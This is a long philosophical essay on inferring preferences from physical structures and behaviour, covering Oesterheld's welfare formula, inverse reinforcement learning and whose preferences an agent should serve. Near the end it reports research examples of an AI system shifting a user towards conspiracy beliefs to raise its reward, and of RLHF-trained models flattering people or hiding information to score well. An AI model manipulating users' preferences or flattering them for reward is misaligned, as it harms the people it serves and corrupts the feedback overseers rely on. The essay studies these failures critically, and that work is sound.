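The likelihood P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would pick this structure. The likelihoods of all the structures that could fill the same space at that step add up to 1, so if a great many of them would serve u equally well, each gets only a small share. The likelihood is therefore small when u rewards entropy, because almost any structure would serve that goal.

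P(u) is the prior, the plausibility of the goal u before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a prior based on Ray Solomonoff's mathematical version of Occam's razor. The prior of u falls as the length of its shortest description in some programming language grows. This is meant to mark down goals that fit the structure only because someone has tailored them to it. It isn't meant to exclude evil or silly goals, and a cruel goal would get a higher prior than a kind one if it were simpler to describe.

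P(str@i) is the overall probability of the structure, which we find by multiplying the likelihood by the prior for each utility function and adding the results. Dividing by P(str@i) makes the posterior weights for each structure add up to 1.

Oesterheld also considered treating goals like diseases, whose probabilities needn't add up to 1 because a patient can have several or none. He chose instead to make the probabilities of goals add up to 1, even for a meaningless structure. In that case, he expects most of the probability to go to constant utility functions, which give every history the same number and so express no preference.

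### A switch and a rock

Oesterheld gives no numerical example, so this one is made up. Suppose a world contains a lamp, X, and there are only three possible utility functions. "X on" assigns 1 to a history in which the lamp is on and 0 to one in which it is off. "X off" does the opposite, and the third function assigns 0 to every history.

One space in this world could hold any of 20 structures, and it holds a switching device that turns the lamp back on whenever it goes off. A chooser who wants the lamp on picks this device with probability 0.4. A chooser who wants it off still picks the device with probability 0.01, because the chooser is only approximately rational. A chooser who doesn't care picks at random, so the probability is 1/20, or 0.05.

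| Utility function | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X on | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.784 |
| X off | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.020 |
| Constant 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.196 |

The products add up to 0.1275, and dividing each of them by this total gives the last column.

Oesterheld defines a structure's welfare in a history h as the average of all the utility functions, each counted by its posterior weight:

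U(str@i) = Σ P(u | str@i) × u(h)

where the sum runs over every possible u. For the device, this comes to 0.784 if the lamp is on and 0.020 if it is off, so the device gains about 0.76 when the lamp is on. Oesterheld calls this quantity expected utility, though he adds that there is no actual utility behind it waiting to be discovered.

Another space that could also hold 20 structures contains a rock. The rock neither helps nor hinders anyone who cares about the lamp, so all three choosers pick it with probability 0.05. Because these likelihoods are equal, the rock's weights stay at the priors of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Its welfare is 0.25 whether the lamp is on or off, so it doesn't affect the choice.

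The device's gain depends heavily on the priors. If they were 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 instead, with the same likelihoods, the gain would be only about 0.30. Oesterheld acknowledges that the priors are subjective and that the likelihoods depend on what we take "u is the goal" to mean. Two people could therefore agree on his formula and on every physical fact but disagree about how much the switch matters.

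### Adding up the whole world

The value of a history is the welfare of every structure at every time step, added together:

W(h) = Σ over time steps i, Σ over structures str at step i, Σ over utility functions u of P(u | str@i) × u(h)

The first two sums replace Harsanyi's list of people, and the third replaces each person's given utility function.

Oesterheld includes every structure because he sees no good way to exclude any. Other preference utilitarians restrict the sum to living beings, conscious beings, persons, or beings with free will. He thinks any of these would be very difficult to define as a yes-or-no property of a physical system. A posterior weight comes in degrees, so he doesn't need a cut-off.

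Because each time step counts separately, a switching device that lasts for 1,000 steps enters the sum 1,000 times. If the lamp stays on throughout, the total is about 765 higher than if it stays off. A second device that keeps turning the lamp off for only 10 steps would have about a hundredth of the influence. Many people would hesitate to give an old woman twice the say of a woman who died at half her age, especially on a matter both cared about equally. The sum for a history also covers only the structures that exist in it, so a history can score higher because it contains more satisfied agents.

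### The problems that Oesterheld admits

No machine can calculate W(h), even for a simulated cellular automaton, because it contains infinite sums and Solomonoff's prior is impossible to compute exactly. Oesterheld adds that in the real world we would also need to know about every particle, and would first have to translate his definitions from cells into physics.

The sums may also not have definite values. There are too many possible utility functions to fit in even an infinite list, so a sum over them can be finite only if nearly all the terms are zero. Solomonoff's prior meets this condition because it assigns zero to every utility function that no program can compute. But the sum over time can still be infinite. If the switching device lasts forever, its total is infinite whether it gains 0.784 or 0.020 at each step, so the two histories would tie.

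Oesterheld subtracts one history from the other term by term before adding. The difference is then about 0.76 at every step in favour of keeping the lamp on, so that history is better. This works when all the differences favour the same history. Otherwise, the answer can depend on the order in which we add them. For example, the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.69, but the same terms add up to about 1.04 if we take two positive terms for every negative one, and other orders give a negative total. Time steps have a natural order, but the infinitely many spaces in an infinite world don't. So two people might disagree about which of two histories is better only because they listed the same objects in a different order. Oesterheld accepts that some histories may be incomparable, or roughly equally good.

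The likelihood also depends on what a rational chooser would do, which philosophers disagree about. Newcomb's paradox is a standard example. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. It put in the million only if it predicted that the player would take the closed box alone. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the money is there. Causal decision theorists take both, because the choice can no longer change what is in them.

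If we find a robot in the middle of this game, set to take only the closed box, whether we infer that it wants money depends on how likely someone who wanted money would be to choose that configuration after the predictor filled the boxes. A chooser who followed evidential decision theory would pick it, but under causal decision theory it is a poor choice, so "wants money" gets a low likelihood. The posterior weight of "wants money" depends on this likelihood, and Oesterheld says that specifying the likelihood seems to require resolving the whole debate between the two theories.

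The lamp example suggests how trivial agents could dominate the total, which Oesterheld can't rule out. Suppose a woman trying to sleep wants the lamp off, and her posterior weight for "X off" is 1. She gains 1 at each step if the lamp is off. Two switching devices together gain about 1.53 if it is on, so the lamp stays on.

She loses because a posterior weight measures how well a goal explains an object, not how much the goal matters to the object or whether anything matters to it at all. We can be nearly as sure of a switch's goal as of a person's goals, and perhaps more sure, since people's goals are harder to infer.

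Tomasik raises the same worry about microscopic processes, which behave a little like thermostats and are vastly more numerous. He replies that even a digital thermostat is much more complex than a bond between two atoms, and that complexity may add moral weight, in which case molecules might not outweigh everyone else. But Oesterheld's formula doesn't give complex objects any extra weight. Complexity enters it only through the prior, which assigns lower probability to more complex goals.

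Even rocks might affect the ranking of histories. The rock in the example has no influence because "X on" and "X off" have equal priors, but a simplicity prior doesn't guarantee that opposite goals will have equal priors. If "X on" were slightly easier to describe, it might have a prior of 0.3 against 0.2 for "X off". Every rock would then gain 0.1 from having the lamp on. With these priors, a device that works to keep the lamp off, as reliably as the first device keeps it on, would gain about 0.71 from having it off, so eight rocks would outweigh it. Since most of the world is inert matter, the ranking might mostly reflect which goals have short descriptions in the chosen programming language.

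### Problems of scale and overlap

The scale of the utility function causes a further problem. Someone who wants to maximise u will ordinarily choose the same structures as someone who wants to maximise 2u or 10¹⁰⁰u, so we can't tell from a structure which of these is its utility function. Only the prior separates them, and "10¹⁰⁰ times u" takes just a few more symbols to write than u. Even if those symbols made its prior a billion times smaller, it would still contribute 10⁹¹ times as much as u to the welfare sum. There are always bigger numbers with short descriptions, so the welfare of one switch at one time step might have no finite value.

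A 0–1 scale would prevent this, but as with the thermostat, it would give the switch the same range as the woman who wants to sleep.

Constant utility functions cause a smaller problem of the same kind. Oesterheld calls them irrelevant to decisions, which is true if the two histories contain the same structures. But if the constant were 5 instead of 0, replacing the switch with the rock would raise the constant function's contribution from 0.196 × 5 to 0.5 × 5. This would increase the total by about 1.5, even though the function was supposed to express no preference. Setting every constant to zero would fix this but would require an extra rule.

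Overlap is harder to fix, and Oesterheld doesn't discuss it. Suppose the switching device occupies 10 cells in a world of 30, and the other 20 cells are inert and can each be in one of two states. The device's 10 cells plus any selection of the others also form a space, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, spaces. If the chooser doesn't care about the inert cells, adding some of them to the structure reduces all three likelihoods by the same factor. That factor cancels in Bayes' theorem, so each structure has the same posterior weights as the device alone. Adding up their contributions makes the lamp worth about 800,000 instead of 0.76.

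The same problem would arise with a brain. The formula counts the brain, the brain without one neuron, and the brain plus any selection of the furniture as separate structures, and it would seem to ascribe the person's preferences to nearly all of them.

This repetition multiplies the preferences of smaller agents more than those of larger ones. In a finite world with N cells, a 10-cell device lies inside 2^(N−10) spaces and a 20-cell device inside 2^(N−20). On this count alone, the smaller device enters the sum 1,024 times as often, and each extra cell an agent needs halves the number of spaces that contain it. The full comparison would be more complicated, since parts of a device may also look goal-directed and some spaces contain both devices. Still, the repetition seems to make trivial agents more likely to dominate.

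Tomasik discusses two cases in which a whole and its parts might both count. The first is a decision, which he describes as an election among neurons. If 55 per cent vote for staying up and 45 per cent for going to sleep, we can count the votes separately or count only the net 10 per cent for staying up, and it makes no difference. This holds as long as we do one or the other, but summing over all structures does both and also counts every grouping in between. The second case is a company, which acts as if it had goals of its own. Tomasik finds it slightly odd that a company could count once for itself and again through the people in it. He is inclined not to care about companies separately, though he isn't sure.

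One could try to avoid overlap by first deciding which structures are the real objects. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) holds that which patterns constitute agents should depend on the system's dynamics. It criticises Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's speculative proposal to choose a "heart" pattern in a cellular automaton and treat whatever protects it as the agent, because the pattern would be chosen from outside the system. A rule for finding agents in the dynamics might exclude the brain-plus-doorknob, but someone would have to supply the rule, and Oesterheld had hoped to avoid a separate test for which objects count.

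### Which things have preferences, and where are they?

The blogger niplav (2023) argues that every form of preference utilitarianism has to solve an identification problem (which physical structures have preferences) and a location problem (where in those structures the preferences are). If only behaviour counts, then every physical system has preferences, and a system in equilibrium, such as a cup of tea that has cooled to room temperature, has apparently satisfied them. niplav considers this nonsensical. Our intuitions about what looks like an agent are also a doubtful guide, because evolution looks rather like one, and few people think we should spend much of our wealth on copying and storing DNA.

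Oesterheld's formula handles the tea example fairly well. Almost any cup of liquid would cool in the same way, so a chooser who wanted a cup at room temperature would have no special reason to pick this one. The formula's implications for evolution are less clear. Evolution is a process, not the contents of some cells at one moment, so it isn't a structure. But a bacterium is a structure, and "make more copies of this DNA" looks like a short description of a goal that the bacterium serves unusually well. If so, the formula implies that we should care about copying DNA after all, on behalf of the bacteria.

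The location problem arises even if we consider only humans, because it is hard to say which of the computations in a brain are the person's preferences. If we infer preferences from choices instead, we have to allow for some irrationality. As niplav points out, if we assume that people always choose what they most prefer, we can never find a preference that someone failed to satisfy. The formula allows for irrationality by using an "approximately rational" chooser, without defining how approximate. It also ascribes the preference to the whole structure, which avoids having to locate it inside the person but creates the overlap problem.

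A mathematical result gives reason to doubt that behaviour alone can identify agents. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine an observer who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer may credit the system with any combination of goal and beliefs about its surroundings for which its behaviour would be the best possible. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation. Every deterministic system even has one on which its actual behaviour is the only best one, because it believes that if it ever acts differently, it will lose all chance of success. A rock, for example, could be said to believe that it must lie still. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such interpretations would often be useful, but their framework doesn't yet include a way to rank interpretations.

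The simplicity prior is one way to rank candidate goals. A goal tailored to everything a person does would have to describe all of that behavior, so it would be very long and its prior tiny. For a rock, the tailored goal is just "lie still". The prior therefore protects well against contrived goals for complicated things but much less against contrived goals for simple ones, where we have to rely on the likelihood instead.

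McGregor and colleagues also ascribe goals and beliefs together, because behaviour doesn't reveal what someone wants unless we know what they believe. Oesterheld ascribes only goals, and he doesn't specify what the imaginary chooser knows. If a man is about to drink from a glass that he doesn't know is poisoned, a fully informed chooser who wanted him to live wouldn't have picked that arrangement of matter. Taken literally, the formula would treat the man's mistake as evidence that he doesn't want to live. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose testing whether a physical system's internal states can be read as beliefs about the hidden facts in a decision problem, and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs. This would help with the poisoned glass case, provided someone first specifies which system and which decision problem to test.

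### Adding a rival explanation

Another approach compares the hypothesis that an object has a goal with the hypothesis that it is a mere mechanism. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does this with Bayes' theorem, starting with even odds. A "device" responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, perhaps with occasional deviations, while an "agent" usually does what best serves some goal.

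A test of the idea used a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis was that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, and the device hypothesis was that it was responding only to its last move and to whatever was in the cell in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds in favour of a device were more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of an agent were about 900 to one. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because no simple reaction would have got it there. When the triangle turned at every wall, the device hypothesis explained its behaviour better than a desire to avoid walls did.

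When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device. Neither hypothesis explained the movement well, but they were the only two available.

A device hypothesis, which explains a system mechanically and attaches no welfare to it, could reduce the influence of trivial agents on Oesterheld's sum. Orseau and colleagues discuss Dennett's view that a thermostat is the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance makes sense. "If it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting", so the two explanations would get similar weight. The switching device is similar. If half its weight went to a mechanical explanation, its gain would fall from 0.76 to 0.38. A falling stone would lose almost all its weight as an agent, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach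 the ground" doesn't. A network that plays Go well would keep nearly all of its weight, because "it wants to win" is short and a mechanical description would be an enormous list of numbers.

Halving the weight of each switch still helps little if there are billions of switches. Orseau and colleagues also assume that someone has already picked out the system and its inputs and outputs, so they don't face the problem of overlap, and they supplied the four candidate goals in the experiment themselves. Their probability is explicitly relative to an observer, because it depends on what the observer knows and how efficiently the observer can use each kind of explanation. That is reasonable for prediction, but in ethics it has the odd consequence that a scientist who became able to predict a mouse neuron by neuron might have less reason to treat it as an agent, even though the mouse hadn't changed.

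*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that this dependence on the observer is unavoidable. On this view, "this agent has preferences" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, and it feels like a plain fact only because humans instinctively interpret one another in the same way. Oesterheld would probably agree with much of this, since he denies that structures have true intentions. But a designer who gives Oesterheld's formula to a machine can't rely on shared instinct. Someone has to choose the programming language, the prior and the chooser's decision theory, and those choices help determine whose preferences prevail.

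Few works seem to follow up directly on the formula. Oesterheld's 2018 preprint, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, keeps the original formula and adapts it to measure how far a being believes that its preferences are satisfied. He remarks that the assumption of rationality works well enough for inferring preferences to avoid "immediate and outright refutation", but seems to fail for beliefs, since people can't report everything that one could deduce from their brain states.

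He suggests there that a better method might ignore an organism's irrelevant physical details and consider only the algorithm it carries out. He mainly has beliefs in mind, but thinks this might help with preferences too. It might also help with overlap, because a brain and the same brain plus a doorknob presumably carry out the same algorithm, which a revised formula could count once. But as Oesterheld notes, interpreting a physical system as performing a computation is difficult. Deciding which algorithm a piece of matter is running may be no easier than deciding which preferences it has.

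## Can an agent find out what someone prefers, and which preferences should it serve?

Oesterheld's formula works backwards from an object to its goals, on the assumption that an approximately rational chooser picked it. Engineers use inverse reinforcement learning for a more modest version of this problem, in which a machine learns a person's goals by watching what she does.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The machine searches by trial and error for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. This works for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but a reward function for scrambling an egg is much harder to write. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell suggested starting from the behaviour and looking for a reward function that would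 make it the best thing to do. A typical program starts with a trial reward function, works out how someone with that reward function would act, compares this with what the person did, and adjusts the function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of, in which Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

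Many of these programs assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better actions more often but not always:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b))

Here Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect if she does a, the sum runs over every action b open to her, and β measures how reliably she picks the best action.

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour doesn't determine her reward function. If a woman walks to work through a park, we could add a bonus for entering the park and an equal penalty for leaving it to her reward function, and all her choices would still be the best ones. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour fixes the reward only up to adjustments of this kind, however rich the data. These adjustments are fairly harmless, and an agent that wants to help her can ignore them, because they change her total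 reward by the same amount whatever she does, at least while the world works as before.

### Five explanations of a blunder

The ambiguity becomes much worse once we allow that people make mistakes. Suppose a club player moves a knight and leaves her queen where a bishop can take it. The obvious explanation is that she wanted to win and overlooked the bishop, but other explanations also fit the move.

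Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns her reward into behaviour, including all her biases and blind spots. If π is her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, then a pair (p, R) fits her when p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, so there is nothing left to learn by watching her longer. All these pairs still fit the chess player:

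- She wants to win, and she plans well except for some blind spots.
- She plans perfectly, and what she wants is to make exactly the moves she makes. Each of them earns 1 and any other move earns 0.
- She is a perfect anti-planner, who always does what is worst by her own reward function, and that function gives −1 to exactly the moves she makes.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these moves whatever her reward function is.
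- She wants to lose, and her planner is the one from the first explanation with every goal turned into its opposite. Losing the queen was one of her rare successes.

Any reward function fits a person's behaviour if we choose a suitable planner, meaning a model of how she turns her preferences into actions. An agent acting on her behalf therefore has no guarantee of doing well. Whatever it does, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible failure under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

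Mindermann and Armstrong show that we can't identify the player's preferences by choosing the simplest pair that fits her behaviour, the way scientists usually choose the simplest theory that fits their data. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of its shortest description in a programming language, as Oesterheld's prior does for a goal. Any pair that fits reproduces her behaviour when we run the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The perfect planner with the odd reward is almost that simple, because it consists of her behaviour plus the short instruction "reward exactly this".

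The sensible pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify where her play falls short of her aims and by how much. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this step without proving it. As one example, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of the buyers would have to include such details. The choice of programming language matters here, as it does for Oesterheld's prior. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name, but they would already have to know which pair was sensible.

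Favoring simpler explanations can't rule out that the player wants to lose either. "Lose" is about as short a goal as "win", and a program that looks for the smallest number is about as short as one that looks for the largest. If an agent gave the two explanations equal probability, their rewards would cancel out, and the agent would have no reason to prefer her winning to her losing.

### When mistakes look like wishes

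Oesterheld's formula avoids the upside-down player because it assumes in advance that the planner is an approximately rational chooser of her brain. Such a chooser would be unlikely to have picked a brain that usually wins if it wanted her to lose. The result depends heavily on this assumption, and nothing in the physics of her brain supports it over the alternatives. The assumption also tends to make the formula treat any systematic weakness she has as part of her goal.

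Suppose she falls for the same trap in every game. Her goal might be to win, or it might be to win only after losing her queen in that trap. Before we see her play, we consider the first goal a thousand times as plausible as the second. A noisily rational player with the first goal would walk into the trap 10 per cent of the time, and one with the second goal would do so 90 per cent of the time. Each time she falls for it, the odds shift towards the second goal by a factor of 9. After four games they have shifted by a factor of 6,561, and the second goal has a probability of about 87 per cent. Her good moves don't shift the odds back, because they fit both goals equally well. An agent trying to help her might now start steering her into the trap.

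If the player had made four unrelated mistakes, no simple goal would have explained them all, and a model that assumes noisy rationality would have treated them as noise. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that such a model fails when errors repeat. Oesterheld's formula starts from her brain rather than her games, but a permanent blind spot in the brain creates the same difficulty, because a chooser who simply wanted her to win would have been more likely to pick a brain without it.

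### How to tell errors from preferences

People often agree that someone has made a mistake. Anyone watching the game would say that she overlooked the bishop. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building some of them into the machine.

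Several researchers have done this for particular errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention programs that allow for people's attitudes to risk, or for their tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. The second kind of program can infer that a man wants to save even if he keeps resolving to save and then spending his wages. One experiment in their survey found that a wrong model of human error can lead to large mistakes about the reward, and that the mistakes shrink as the model improves. But Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to find a completely accurate model. Learning the model from data has proved difficult in practice, and the data can't supply all the assumptions.

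In a research agenda he posted online in 2019, Armstrong proposed starting instead from the judgements people make when they imagine two situations and find one better, then combining these partial preferences into a utility function. If we could see that the chess player had pictured the queen still on the board after her move, we would know that she had made a mistake. This approach uses more evidence than behaviour provides, but someone still has to decide which mental events count as preferences and how to combine them when they conflict.

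We could also just ask her. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof of why this might be necessary. If two possible worlds would produce exactly the same record of behaviour, but a different action is best in each, then any method that relies on the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. More records of the same kind don't help, though reliable statements of preference can. The word "reliable" matters, because speech is behaviour too. The upside-down player would also say that she had wanted to win. And even honest people give different answers when someone asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, as Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, note in their review of the psychology. (People who lie about their preferences on purpose pose a separate problem.)

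Other recent theorems show more exactly what an observer has to assume. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a new subscriber to a film service. If we assume only that her choices become nearly as good as possible on average, we can learn which option is best for her, and copying her latest choice is good enough. But we can't learn how much better it is than the others, which a utilitarian needs to know. We can learn this if we assume that she settles into noisy rationality with a known β. If she then picks thrillers twice as often as comedies, thrillers are worth about 0.69/β more to her. Halving our estimate of β would double the estimated difference, and the same problem arose with careful and careless annotators in RLHF.

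Inattention causes a similar ambiguity. The chess player may have missed the bishop because checking every diagonal takes effort. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) shows that an analyst who knows the cost of gathering information can reconstruct someone's utility function, but if the cost is also unknown, arbitrary combinations of cost and utility can fit the person's behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) examines what we can learn from several imperfect people if we are told in advance how far from optimal each of them might be, which also has to come from a source other than their behavior.

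Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Observation to Intervention* that an agent might do better by experimenting. They model a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success, like a gambler with several slot machines. Suppose two machines pay out 80 and 40 per cent of the time, but the gambler notices only half of her wins. Her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased gambler whose machines pay out 40 and 20 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two gamblers apart.

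A gambler with confirmation bias, who explains away losses on a machine she believes in, may stay with the worse machine forever, and an observer could easily conclude that she prefers it. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer can detect this bias by making the machine fail many times in a row, since an unbiased gambler would give up on it and the biased one would carry on. The same test cannot detect a gambler who overlooks her wins, because she notices losses as well as an unbiased gambler does. The test also requires an agent that is supposed to satisfy someone's preferences to make her lose deliberately. Passive observation would avoid this, but whether it could reveal confirmation bias remains an open question.

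### Mistaken and idealised wishes

An agent that could identify everyone's preferences would still have to decide which of them to serve. A man may want to drink from a glass he doesn't know is poisoned, but hardly anyone thinks the agent should let him. In a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour, Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable frame of mind for rational choice.

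The poisoned glass doesn't really require this distinction if utility functions cover whole histories. The man already prefers histories in which he survives, and he is only wrong about which action leads to one. Idealisation matters more when the person already knows the facts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who wants to be healthier and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. Both times, she knows what fast food does to her. Kanwal and Tran would say that her preferences have layers, from momentary wants up to long-term commitments and values, and that these can conflict. Harsanyi's test would settle the matter only if we knew which frame of mind was suitable. Many people would choose the one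 in which she made the rule, assuming she was calm, but she might have made it in a fit of guilt.

Careful reasoning also may not lead each person to a single set of preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some participants changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. If a good argument for the other side would have had the same effect, a person's idealised preferences depend partly on which side's argument she hears first.

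Idealisation also gives the agent a reason to overrule people. If it can dismiss any stated wish as something the person wouldn't want on reflection, then much of what it does depends on how the designer defines reflection. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about objectives that privilege one set of preferences. They don't object to this if it leads to good behaviour, but they say that choosing the set is itself a moral decision.

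### Wishes about other people

Some preferences are well informed and stable but seem too nasty to count. Suppose 1,000 spectators would each gain 0.01 units of utility from seeing a man humiliated, and he would lose 5. The total is 5 units higher if the agent humiliates him.

Harsanyi proposed leaving preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice out of the sum. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Russell, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, was inclined to have machines exclude sadistic preferences too. He was less sure about envy and pride, which are far more common and play a part in many people's self-esteem.

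We can write the rule down by splitting A's utility into A's own welfare and a concern for B's:

u_A = w_A + c × w_B

Suppose A's utility is u_A = w_A + c × w_B, where w_A and w_B are A's and B's own welfare. If c is positive, A cares about B, and if it is negative, A wants B to do badly. Harsanyi's proposal to exclude antisocial preferences amounts to replacing any negative c with 0. This still leaves a choice about how to treat envy. If A minds the gap between B's welfare and her own, then u_A = w_A − k(w_B − w_A), which equals (1 + k)w_A − k × w_B. Removing the last term takes out the ill will but leaves A's own welfare multiplied by 1 + k. With k at 0.5, her welfare would count for half as much again as that of someone who had never envied anybody. We could reset that multiplier to 1 as well, but that would go beyond deleting antisocial preferences.

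A more basic objection is that the rule brings in a second moral theory. Preference utilitarianism was supposed to count people's wishes without grading them by moral worth. If goodwill is a reason to exclude the spectators' wishes, it is unclear why it doesn't also exclude a rich man's wish for a third yacht while his neighbours go hungry. A defender can reply that the theory always had a moral premise that didn't come from anyone's preferences, since it counts everyone equally whether or not people want that. This seems right, and it makes the exclusion less awkward for the theory, but the designer still has to state and defend the extra premise. The agent also has to recognise malice, and a victim's wish to see her attacker in prison can look very similar.

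Counting people's kind wishes for others can also be a problem, because it favors those who are loved by more people. Suppose Sara and Luke are competing for one scholarship, which is worth 1 unit to Sara and 1.5 to Luke. Sara's two parents each gain half as much as she does if she gets it, and Luke has no family. The total is 2 if Sara gets it and 1.5 if Luke does, so it goes to Sara. The effect is larger when people care about each other's whole utility, including the part that comes from caring about others. If the utility of each partner in a couple is their own welfare plus half of the other's utility, then a benefit worth 1 to either of them adds 2 to the total. If the fraction is nine-tenths, it adds 10.

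In the 1970s the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that counting "external" preferences, which are about what other people should have, is a form of double counting. A utilitarian could exclude all of them, kind and cruel alike, and so avoid judging which ones deserve to count. But that would ignore much of what people care about, since parents often want things for their children more than anything for themselves. It might also exclude a woman's wish that a visitor leave her diary alone, because that wish concerns what the visitor does. The exclusion makes more sense when an agent is dividing a scholarship between families than when it is helping one mother plan her savings. Oesterheld's formula includes every utility function over histories without filtering out external preferences.

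### Learning to want less

Some people stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Jon Elster wrote about them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

An agent might be able to fund evening classes in only one of two villages. In the first, women have always gone to school, and a place in a class is worth 0.8 to each of them. In the second, women were kept at home by their families and no longer see the point of education, so a place is worth 0.2 to each of them. The sum favours the first village by four to one. The women in the second village would miss out on the classes because they have adjusted to being denied schooling. Normalisation may not correct this, because it changes the ends of each woman's scale but not where she places the classes on it. Kanwal and Tran mention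 feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences about work, care and risk at face value where unequal power has shaped them.

Some of these women would probably want the classes much more if they had tried them. But people adapt to good circumstances as well as bad ones, so there are many lives that a woman doesn't want now but would like once she was used to them. Adapting isn't always a sign of injustice. Someone who loses her hearing and builds a life she loves around sign language has also changed what she wants in response to a loss, and it would be insulting for an agent to discount her contentment. The difference seems to be that someone wronged the women in the village, and an agent would need a view about fair treatment to tell the two cases apart.

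### Preferences that the agent can change

A powerful agent might change people's preferences as well as learn them, as in Muehlhauser and Helm's example of the machine that rewires people's brains. Carroll and colleagues model this with a reward function that depends on a person's state of mind, which the agent's actions can alter. The designer then has to choose whether to evaluate outcomes by the preferences the person has at the start, at each moment, or at the end.

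Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he doesn't want to see them, but if the system shows them to him, he becomes a believer and wants more. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so over three or more steps, converting him gives a higher total score than doing nothing. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have an objective close to this one. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in simple cases with two possible reward functions, an agent that plans far enough ahead will change someone's preferences if changing them permanently leads to a higher average reward.

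Scoring everything by Bob's final preferences is worse still, because it ignores the original Bob's objections and rewards the agent for converting him even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual form of RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then score well by flattering them or hiding information. Such flattery is a known problem in language models, though it may also have other causes.

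If the agent serves Bob's initial preferences, it gains nothing by making him easier to please. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learned his preferences, it will keep him one, and will try to restore his belief if he starts to have doubts. The July 2026 version of *Constructive Alignment* notes that inverse reinforcement learning favours early preferences because it learns from what people did before the agent started to act.

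Serving people's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that the agent will avoid changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He won't pursue it unless his assistant encourages him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores his new life at −10 per step. An agent that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him one, however much he comes to regret it.

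Oesterheld's formula handles time differently, because it adds up the utilities that the person at each step assigns to the whole history. Suppose there are 100 steps. If the agent leaves Bob alone, he gives that history a utility of 0.9 at every step, for a total of 90. If the agent converts him after the first step, the original Bob gives that history 0 at that step and the new Bob gives it 1 at each of the other 99, for a total of 99. So the formula would rank converting him higher, because the new Bob is slightly easier to satisfy and the original Bob is counted at only one step.

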